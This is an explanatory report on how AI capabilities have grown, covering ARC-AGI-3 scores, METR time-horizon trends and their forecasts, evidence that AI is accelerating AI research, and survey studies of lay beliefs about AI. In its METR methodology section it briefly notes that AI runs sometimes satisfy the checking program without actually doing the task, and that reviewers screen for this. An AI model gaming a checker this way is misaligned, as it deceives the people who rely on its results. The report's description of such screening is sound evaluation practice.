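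The same year, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reported abrupt changes at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers call an ability emergent merely because nobody trained the model for it, whether or not it appeared suddenly.

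*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, since researchers have also observed sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal workings. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. A jump in a score is therefore a reason to look for a finer measure, and a smooth curve on that measure is good evidence that the particular ability did not jump.

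### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

Even test designers can see a sudden jump where another measure shows steady improvement. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, after OpenAI's models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. François Chollet, who devised the test, called this a "step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

He had a good case. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on a later version of the test, reports that language models that don't reason at length before answering still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in 2026. So o3 had a component that its predecessors lacked. But programs written for the Foundation's competitions and their forerunners had already reached about 20% in 2020 and 53.5% in 2024. Someone who tracked the best score by any program would have seen a much more gradual rise than someone who tracked only OpenAI's general models.

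ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with unfamiliar games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games, but the best model scored 0.5% at launch. The best verified result in July was 7.8%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In August, Claude Opus 5 scored 30%, according to a headline in Four Signals' *Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September figure. In November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reported 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

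| Month in 2026 | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | 30% | −0.8 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | +0.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | +1.3 |

In December, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, put Fable 5.2 slightly higher, at 81.2%.

The record rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months, or from −5.3 to +1.3 in log-odds. The rows between the first and last rule out a step in the strict sense, though someone who saw only those two rows would probably call it one. On a logistic curve, log-odds rise by the same amount each month, but the record gained 2.8 in about four months, 3.0 in the next two and 0.8 in the two after that. This looks like a steep S-curve that was steepest in the summer, but five models from two companies are too few to settle its shape. The record can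 change only when a company releases a model, so it would look jagged even if the companies' research advanced smoothly.

Part of the rise comes from the scale. For each level of ARC-AGI-3 that a system finishes, the Foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful human took by the number the system took, and squares the result. The score is therefore not the share of games solved. If the human took 20 actions, a system that improves from 80 actions to 40 raises its score on that level from about 6% to 25%.

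| Actions by the system | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| More than 100 | 0%, because the run stops at five times the human figure |
| 100 | 4% |
| 80 | 6% |
| 60 | 11% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 20 | 100% |

Each step down the table from 100 actions to 20 saves 20 actions, but the last step, from 40 to 20, adds 75 points to the score. Later levels also count for more, so in a five-level game, a player who is as efficient as the human but completes only the first three levels scores 40%.

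Log-odds are therefore a rough guide here, since a score of 25% may mean that a system finished everything at half the human's efficiency. The scoring rules can be used to check how much of the rise is real. A system gets at least about 4% of a level's possible score for finishing it, so a model that scored 0.5% in March can have finished at most about an eighth of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily. A system's score for a game also can't exceed the weighted share of levels it finished, so Fable 5.2 finished at least 79%. Going from an eighth to 79% is a large improvement on any scale, but the gain in log-odds is 3.3, half the gain calculated from the scores themselves.

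The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup, but Sol finished all six levels with the two settings on. GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard setup rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, and it reached 99.9% on a setup that preserved its reasoning.

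As with the multiplication of parts in the first section, a system's reasoning can improve for a long time without much effect on its score if it forgets what it has learned about a game. Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% by having it write each game's rules as a program and test them. However, they reran the games where it did worse and kept the better result, and the public games are easier than those used for the official scores.

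However, a single missing part is probably not the full explanation. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a competition system that scored 75.56% with an openly available model, and attributes the score to many complementary choices in design and training. Scores on the standard setup also kept rising throughout the autumn, even though it still lacked the fuller memory.

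Scores on individual games may still jump from failure to success. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had built for such games, while on another it scored 0% both ways. The official test averages scores across 55 games, so the average could rise smoothly even if the score on every game jumped suddenly.

On this evidence, the rise on ARC-AGI-3 is best described as a steep S-curve that the scoring exaggerated. It is harder to say how much of the rise came from better models and how much from better memory. The Foundation could find out by rerunning the March models with the memory that later models had. If Opus 4.6 then came close to Fable 5.2, memory was what it had lacked; if it still failed most levels, the models themselves had improved.

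Repeated runs of each game would also help distinguish gradual improvement from a sudden step. If improvement is gradual, successive models should finish a given level in, say, 20%, 50% and then 80% of their attempts, whereas a step would take them from almost never finishing it to almost always. Publishing the number of levels finished and actions used would show whether a model that still scored 4% had already halved its wasted moves.

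## What shape progress in computing and AI has taken

Whether people are wrong to expect a technology to improve in a straight line depends on how it actually improves. The record for computer chips is long enough to settle this, but the record for AI covers only about seven years, and specialists still disagree about the shape of its progress.

### Older technologies

In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years, and chip makers kept roughly to that pace for decades. In its general form, Moore's law is that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage each year. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright had proposed that cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles, rather than each year.

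Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two rules and four others on cost records for 62 technologies. They forecast the later years of each record from the earlier ones and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. The two were hard to tell apart because production had also grown exponentially. If total output Q grows as e^(g·t) and cost falls as Q^(−w), then cost falls as e^(−w·g·t), which is Moore's law. Their forecasts would clearly differ only if the growth rate of production changed. The same uncertainty applies to AI. If progress depends on ever-larger investment, a pause in investment would slow it, but a trend plotted only against time would not predict the slowdown.

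A steady percentage rate of progress is an average over many products, and individual technologies can improve much less evenly. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, Sood and Tellis (2005) studied 14 technologies in four markets, including computer memory and printers. Few followed the single S-curve that management textbooks describe. Most had long flat periods broken by sharp improvements.

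Very large jumps are rarer. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on a search by the research group AI Impacts for events that each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The group found ten robust cases and 53 smaller or less certain ones. Nuclear weapons were among the ten because they released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but they brought no clear jump in energy per dollar. The ten cases show that such jumps happen, but because the researchers searched specifically for jumps, the count can't be used to estimate how likely one is in a new technology.

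### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long people take to complete a set of tasks. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. Nguyen and Fithian report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people typically attempt each of the 228 tasks. METR combines the times of those who succeed using a geometric mean, which is less affected by a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid time and uses an expert's estimate instead.

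An AI system then tries each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it satisfied the checking program without doing the job. METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, α stands for the system's ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time t doubles. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

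The curve has two unknowns, so two horizons are enough to determine it. METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The other rows below are calculated from these two figures.

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
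| 8 hours | 26% |

Success rates decline gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the time horizon. GPT-5 had some chance of completing a full day's task and sometimes failed at five-minute ones. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

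In the last step, METR plots each system's horizon against its release date. METR calculates the horizons without using the dates, so the method doesn't force the points onto an exponential. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date).

The people METR times know as little about a project as a new hire does, so METR thinks its times are longer than an experienced employee would need. Its tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and AI agents do worse on messy ones. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both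 are tenfold gains. GPT-4's successors passed through that easier range, so part of their apparent progress may have required little improvement in ability. This doesn't explain the later gains, which are measured in hours.

The estimated growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while treating the human task times as uncertain. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies every task time by the same factor shifts all the horizons together and leaves the doubling time unchanged. Errors that grow with task length would change the doubling time. METR may have introduced such an error by giving its hardest tasks to its strongest people, but this remains untested.

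### From minutes to a working week

METR's first estimate was a doubling every seven months. Later estimates have been shorter.

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | about 210 days |
| 2024 | about 185 days |
| 2025, up to August | about 135 days |
| Recent pace, as of early 2026 | about 110 days |
| As of November 2026 | about 110 days |

The first three figures come from ryan_greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The fourth is converted from the estimate in *METR Time Horizons* that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Before that analysis, METR (2026) had moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

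By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the suite held only 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. With so few unsolved tasks left, small choices in the analysis began to matter. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent horizons by up to 20% and changed early ones less. In May it added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

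On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's replacement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its tasks are much longer and more open-ended. The main result, which Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, is that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

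If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about 600-fold since March 2023, when GPT-4's was four minutes. That is a little over nine doublings in three and a half years, or one every four and a half months. At METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would now be a little over four hours.

None of these steps was a jump by AI Impacts' standard. GPT-5 improved on the previous record of 1 hour 50 minutes by about a quarter, or about two months of progress at the old pace. The step from Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Opus 4.6 was much bigger, with around nine months of progress at that pace in two and a half months. That is still far less than a century of progress, and the error bars are wide enough that the true step may have been smaller.

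### What the early part of a curve can't tell

If an exponential and an S-curve start out together, the S-curve falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. It is 1% lower at 1% of its ceiling and 10% lower at 10%, and it falls to half the exponential only at its midpoint.

Here is the arithmetic for a horizon that starts at one hour and at first doubles every four months.

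| Months | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling of 1,000 hours | S-curve, ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 8 | 4 hours | 4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 16 hours | 14 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 60 hours | 39 hours |
| 32 | 256 hours | 204 hours | 72 hours |

METR's margin of error for a single model has usually been about a factor of two each way, so one measurement can't reveal the bend until the curve is halfway up. Measurements of several successive models can reveal it sooner because their errors partly cancel, but shared errors, such as inaccurate timings for the long tasks, don't cancel.

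The ceiling of an S-curve is even harder to estimate than its bend. After 16 months, the two S-curves in the table differ by two hours, but their ceilings differ by 900 hours. METR says it did not fit S-curves because, with only the left side of the curve visible, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. It also saw no slowdown that would call for an S-curve.

### The forecast of a levelling-off

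Ge and colleagues disputed that last point. They fitted a single S-curve to METR's data and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote. METR had said its own fit put the midpoint far in the future.

Part of the explanation is how each side measures error. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizon itself, so missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by a tenth adds more error than overestimating GPT-4's four minutes threefold. The last few models therefore dominate the fit, and through late 2025 those models lay close to a straight line, as points in the middle of an S-curve do. By Ge and colleagues' own scoring, the S-curve fit much better than METR's exponential, but they acknowledged that curves fitted to different targets can't be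 compared fairly.

In their main, two-part model, a system's horizon is proportional to

b·(1 + γ·r)

where b is basic ability, r is the quality of the trained reasoning, γ is its weight, and b and r each follow an S-curve. The fit put the midpoint for b in November 2024 and the midpoint for r in June 2026. On this account reasoning arrived just as the basic models were slowing, and kept the overall curve rising. The next slowdown would then need a new breakthrough to cancel it.

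This idea of stacked S-curves fits the history of other technologies well. But if all the curves are under way from the start, their product's growth rate can only fall, so doubling times should get longer, and METR's have got shorter. The fitted model avoids this problem because the 1 in its formula lets growth speed up when reasoning comes in. So stacked S-curves can describe an acceleration if a new curve is added.

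The single S-curve's forecast failed almost at once. The curve's midpoint was in mid-2025, when the leading horizon was between 1.5 and 2.25 hours. Its ceiling was twice as high, so it must have been around three to five hours. METR had already published a result of about five hours for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, though that model was not among the 15 in the analysis. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours.

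The two-part model's forecast did not hold much longer. In the model, b is past its midpoint by June 2026 and r is exactly at its midpoint, so the horizon can grow less than fourfold after that. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months gives about seven hours for the summer of 2026, when the model and METR's old trend line still agreed, so the model's ceiling is less than 28 hours. The reported horizon of a working week is well above that. METR's new tasks differ from the old ones, and its estimates of long horizons are uncertain, but the error would have to be large for the forecast to be right. Ge and colleagues had presented the model as a plausible alternative and asked that later data be used to choose between the models. So far, later data fit an exponential better, with faster growth than METR first estimated.

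*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander's reply published in May, notes that United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates about to level off in countries where they kept falling. It argues that anyone who says a trend will bend soon should be able to name what will bend it. Someone who can't should fall back on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has.

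Under the rule, a trend that has lasted a years has a t / (a + t) chance of ending within the next t years. Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, so a is 7 and the chance of its ending within two years is 2/9, or 22%. But the result depends on what counts as the trend. The faster doubling dates from about the start of 2024, so it was 2.4 years old in May 2026, and the same rule gives it a 45% chance of ending within two years.

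The rule also gives odd results when extended far into the future. Tenfold growth a year for another seven years would turn a 40-hour horizon into about 200,000 years of one person's work, and it is hard to say what a task of that length would be. Cotra suspects the measure starts to break down much earlier, at a few weeks, because long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones. A team can often finish a month's project faster by dividing it up, but several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test. If projects could be divided perfectly, a system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could do a project of any size, and its horizon would jump from weeks to years without a comparable improvement in ability. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a large project well is itself a long task.

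### The case for acceleration

Some specialists expect doubling times to keep getting shorter. They usually argue that better AI will do more of the research that produces better AI. Growth with ever-shorter doubling times is called superexponential. If one doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. No real quantity can follow such a curve to the end, so people who forecast this kind of growth should also explain what would stop it.

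The best evidence for the loop so far comes from inside Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers with access to the company's internal data examined how much AI was speeding up its work. They estimated that scores on a benchmark index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR also estimated that capabilities more broadly had improved about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up but had no decisive proof, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

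Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pointed out that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the speed-up compounds. That conclusion depends heavily on the condition. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he did before, but he is less sure that progress would then feed on itself.

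For that to happen, he argues, better models must supply more research labour, the labour must add to total research effort, and the effort must produce better models. METR's report strengthened his belief in the first link. His belief in the second changed only a little. A doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power refutes the strictest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still slow progress later. Some of the recent speed-up came from easier progress, such as the gains from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), rather than extra effort. This supports the third link, but the easy gains may run out.

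The acceleration is harder to see in METR's public trend. If the pace had nearly doubled since October 2025, the doubling time should have fallen from 135 days in 2025 to about 70, but METR's latest figure is around 110. A trend line fitted over several years would blend the old pace with the new, which may explain some of the difference. Anthropic may also have pulled ahead of other AI developers.

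Forecasts from this camp have missed in both directions. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, included a superexponential projection of METR's measure. A commenter in tdo's discussion read it as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August 2025, and the record in April 2026 was 1.5 hours. ryan_greenblatt had also seen a fair case for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, about three and a half times GPT-5's.

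Cotra erred the other way. In January 2026 she expected a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. A working week is at the top of her first range and well below her second guess, so she may have overcorrected, though December's models could still change that.

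*METR Time Horizons* forecast a milder slowdown, in which the tenfold yearly growth would ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computation and could no longer grow faster than the total. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, which is the pace reported in November. The slowdown hasn't come yet, but the forecast covers another year.

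### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

All of these forecasts extend a line through benchmark results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this line is weak evidence of how well AI does real work. He compares what the benchmarks would imply with figures OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs on tasks that arise inside the companies.

METR hasn't tested every recent model, so Naam uses estimates converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Forecasters have translated ECI scores into METR-style hours. At an 80% success rate, the translated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 110 for both. For 1 September, the conversion gives the leading model an 80% horizon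 of 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply estimates of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

He also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. This is the more important half of his argument. A growing gap means that real work follows a different curve from the extrapolations, rather than the same curve with a delay. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would take about a year and a half to make up at a doubling every 3.6 months.

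Naam answers three objections. One is that ECI might not be the ideal measure, and METR's own figures lend this some support. Its longest 80% horizon in April was 1.5 hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, this becomes a little under four hours by September, not 26.7. Against OpenAI's 12 minutes that is still a gap of nearly 20 times, but Naam's headline figure was 133. (The April record may be too low a starting point, since METR added a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May.)

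Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. Naam has little Anthropic data to answer this, and he blames the company for not publishing any of comparable quality. The objection doesn't apply to the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with their own benchmark scores, but it does apply to the larger ratios, which use the leading model from any company.

The third objection, about impossible tasks, could matter more than it seems. Suppose 15% of the requests at a company are ones that no system could complete, because the data don't exist or the request makes no sense. To reach 80% overall, a system must succeed at 94% of the rest, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. On METR's curve, raising the required success rate from 80% to 94% shortens the horizon by the same factor as raising it from 50% to 80%. That factor is 5.5 for GPT-5 and nearly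 14 for Opus 4.6, whose 50% and 80% horizons METR first put at 14.5 hours and 63 minutes. If more than a fifth of the requests were impossible, no system could reach 80% overall, however short the tasks.

So a modest share of hopeless requests could explain much of the gap in level, but a constant share couldn't explain slower growth. Naam's evidence for slower growth is one company's data over about four months, in which a change in what employees ask the system to do could easily be mistaken for a change in its ability. He published in late November, and nothing has yet tested whether the internal horizons will keep lagging.

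METR would accept much of his case. It has warned that AI agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, citing MIT Technology Review. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the magazine he wasn't surprised. These judgments are nearly all-or-nothing, though, so the count of useful designs can stay at zero while the designs improve.

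### Which quantity

Some of the disagreement disappears once people say what they are measuring. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4–5x per Year*, found that the computation used to train leading models has grown exponentially, doubling every five to six months. This computation is an input, and it grows because companies spend more and chips improve.

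Suppose a system's ability, the α in METR's formula, rises by a fixed amount each time computation doubles. Ability then rises in a straight line over the years. The 50% horizon is 2^(α/β), so it grows exponentially if β stays the same, while the score on a fixed test still follows an S-curve. The same progress can therefore be accurately plotted as a straight line, an exponential or an S-curve, depending on the measure. For the same reason, a faster rise in an index such as ECI, which has no natural unit, should appear as a shorter doubling time for the horizon.

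The rate also depends on the kind of task. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models do when they must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Across 43 benchmarks, leading models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of roughly three minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled about once a year since 2019. Most of the difference between three minutes and many hours presumably comes from letting models think at length and use tools, though the two sets of tasks also differ.

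Economic effects are even further removed. METR says an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can check. Each employer also has to find a system reliable enough before using it.

Mowshowitz and Naam reach opposite verdicts on *AI 2027* for this reason. Mowshowitz judges that AI's speedup of AI research is several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Naam finds that the tasks AI can reliably handle at work are less than a hundredth as long as the scenario predicted.

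## What lay people believe computers can do now and later

Specialists who know METR's data and the companies' internal figures still disagree about what AI can reliably do at work. Most lay people know neither, so they may be wrong about what AI can do now, even before they try to predict its progress. For his 2018 dissertation, Meikle ran six studies to test whether Americans underestimate what AI can do and how fast it will improve, and whether they resist conclusions they dislike. He recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks, and paid them 10 to 30 cents each.

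### Twelve tasks in September 2017

In the first study, 213 people gave the year when they thought computers or robots would be able to do, or had already done, each of twelve tasks. They could also answer "never". Meikle chose four tasks he considered already done, four where success was a matter of judgment, and four that no machine had done.

| Task | Status in 2017, according to Meikle | Median answer | "Never" |
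|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human in an image-matching contest | Done in 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | Done in 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional at poker | Done in 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | Done in 2017 | 2020 | 5% |
| Translate as well as a human | Debatable | 2025 | 15% |
| Write computer programs as good as a human's | Debatable | 2030 | 15% |
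| Write news articles that pass as human work | Debatable | 2030 | 29% |
| Produce music that passes as human work | Debatable | 2030 | 30% |
| Host a game show | Not done | 2030 | 26% |
| Organise a fundraiser | Not done | 2050 | 41% |
| Write a blockbuster screenplay | Not done | Never | 52% |
| Found a religion | Not done | Never | 73% |

For each of the first four tasks, more than half of the participants gave a year that was still to come. The clearest case is poker, for which the median answer was 2020, even though a program called Libratus had beaten four professionals in a 20-day tournament earlier in 2017. For cancer, Meikle's evidence is that IBM's Watson system, given data on 1,000 patients, proposed the same treatments as doctors in 99% of cases. Proposing a treatment isn't the same as identifying the type of cancer, so people who chose a later year weren't clearly wrong.

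Computers had already done the first four tasks, so people's answers on those could only underestimate what machines can do today. People could have been too optimistic about the last four, but the median answers correctly placed those tasks in the future.

People also gave similar dates for tasks computers had already done and tasks they hadn't. The median was 2030 both for identifying cancers and for hosting a game show. Many people may have had no date in mind and written down a round year in the future. Meikle asked everyone for a range they were 90% sure of, which could have shown how much they were guessing, but reported only the medians and the share of "never" answers.

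### Human-level AI and a dollar in the bank

In the second study, 388 people answered one of two questions from earlier surveys of AI experts. One was about machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The other was about the Turing test, which a program passes if, after an hour of typed conversation, a human questioner can't tell whether it is a person. Meikle predicted that lay people would give later dates than the experts.

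| Chance that it has happened | Human-level AI, lay people | Human-level AI, experts | Turing test, lay people | Turing test, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2021 | 2022 | 2020 | 2020 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2045 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 90% | 2055 | 2075 | 2050 | 2075 |

Each lay median was as early as the experts' or earlier, and the two lay dates for a 90% chance were 20 and 25 years earlier. The lay medians were also closer together. For human-level AI, the dates for a 10% and a 90% chance were 34 years apart, compared with 53 years for the experts.

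The expert forecasts are a weak basis for comparison. The dates for human-level AI came from 170 of the 550 people approached for a survey, and those for the Turing test came from 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. All of them had answered by 2013, years before Meikle's participants. Experts' views can also change quickly. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, a bigger difference than the five-year gap between Meikle's lay people and the experts he compared them with.

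The third study was about bank interest, not technology. Meikle asked 455 people to imagine that a bank gave them $1 to deposit at a fixed rate of interest, and to guess, without calculating, how much they would have after 20 and 40 years. Each person saw one of six rates, from 10% to 500% a year. The results after 20 years at the four lowest rates were as follows.

| Interest rate | Correct answer | Median error | Error as a share of the correct answer | Guessed too low |
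|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | $3.73 | 55% | 61% |
| 25% | $87 | $66 | 76% | 80% |
| 50% | $3,325 | $3,285 | 99% | 98% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | $1.03 million | 98% | 92% |

Meikle measured accuracy by the error in dollars, which grows with the interest rate even if people are always wrong by the same percentage. But the percentage error, calculated here from his figures, also rises steeply until it nears 100%, which supports his conclusion that people do worse with faster growth. A longer wait had a similar effect. At 10% interest, 79% of participants guessed too low for year 40, up from 61% for year 20.

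In his discussion, Meikle compares growth of 50% or 100% a year to the growth of computing power. Elsewhere he cites a doubling every two years, which is about 41% a year. That is close to his 50% condition, where the typical guess was almost worthless.

### Whether a misjudged curve explains the answers

Meikle concludes that people's ignorance of current AI is unsurprising, because they underestimate exponential growth and computing power has grown exponentially. But none of his studies measured both underestimation and knowledge of AI in the same people, so he couldn't check whether those who gave the lowest estimates for the bank deposit were also the ones who thought poker was still beyond machines.

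The bias could in principle produce such ignorance. Someone who last paid attention to computers in 2007 might estimate their current abilities by extrapolating from memory, and assume too little progress. A simpler explanation is that most participants hadn't heard about Libratus. Its victory had been in the news for months at most, and knowing about it requires no extrapolation.

The second study is a bigger problem for his theory. An error in extending an exponential curve grows with the length of the forecast, so people who think machines are still years from winning at poker should date human-level AI too late by an even wider margin. Instead, lay people's dates for it were earlier than the experts'. Together, the medians imply rapid progress, from matching images as well as people in 2020 to doing most professions 20 years later. Different people answered the two sets of questions,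 though, so perhaps no individual believed both. The experts may also have been too cautious, so the result doesn't show that the lay dates were too early.

Meikle illustrates his theory with a self-driving car that is 34% as capable as a human driver. He argues that someone who thinks linearly would expect a long wait, though at an exponential pace the car is only one tripling away from human level. This argument works only if driving ability is a quantity that can triple. If 34% is the share of trips the car completes without help, its odds of success are about 1 to 2. A car that completes 99.99% of trips has odds of 9,999 to 1, which is about 14 doublings away. In this example, the expected wait depends more on how ability is measured than on whether progress is assumed to be linear or exponential.

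In a pilot study, Meikle also asked 100 people when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States. Their median answer was 2055. He had asked Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, the same question at a conference. Russell called himself more pessimistic than most experts and thought it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030. Meikle took the gap as a sign that lay people might be surprised by how soon such cars became common.

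So far the lay answer looks better. Even with the superforecaster Dan Mayland's yearly doubling, driverless cars would make only 17.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, and ride-hailing is a small part of all driving. Getting to 90% of all miles by then would mean replacing most of the cars on American roads in about four years. The lay median could still be too early or too late. The answer depends partly on how soon people replace their cars, and an AI expert has no special knowledge of that. Disagreement between lay people and an expert is therefore poor evidence that the lay people are wrong.

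### Unwelcome conclusions

Meikle's last three studies examined what people will accept. In the fourth, 802 people compared the intelligence of computers with that of either humans or chimpanzees, depending on their group. They first chose which was more intelligent and by how much, with options of 100, 1,000 or a million times. They then chose how much more intelligent computers become each year, from 1% to 250%. A program calculated what their answers implied for 50 years later. Someone who thought humans were 1,000 times more intelligent, and that computers improved by 50% a year, read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Participants then rated their agreement with the result from 1 to 7.

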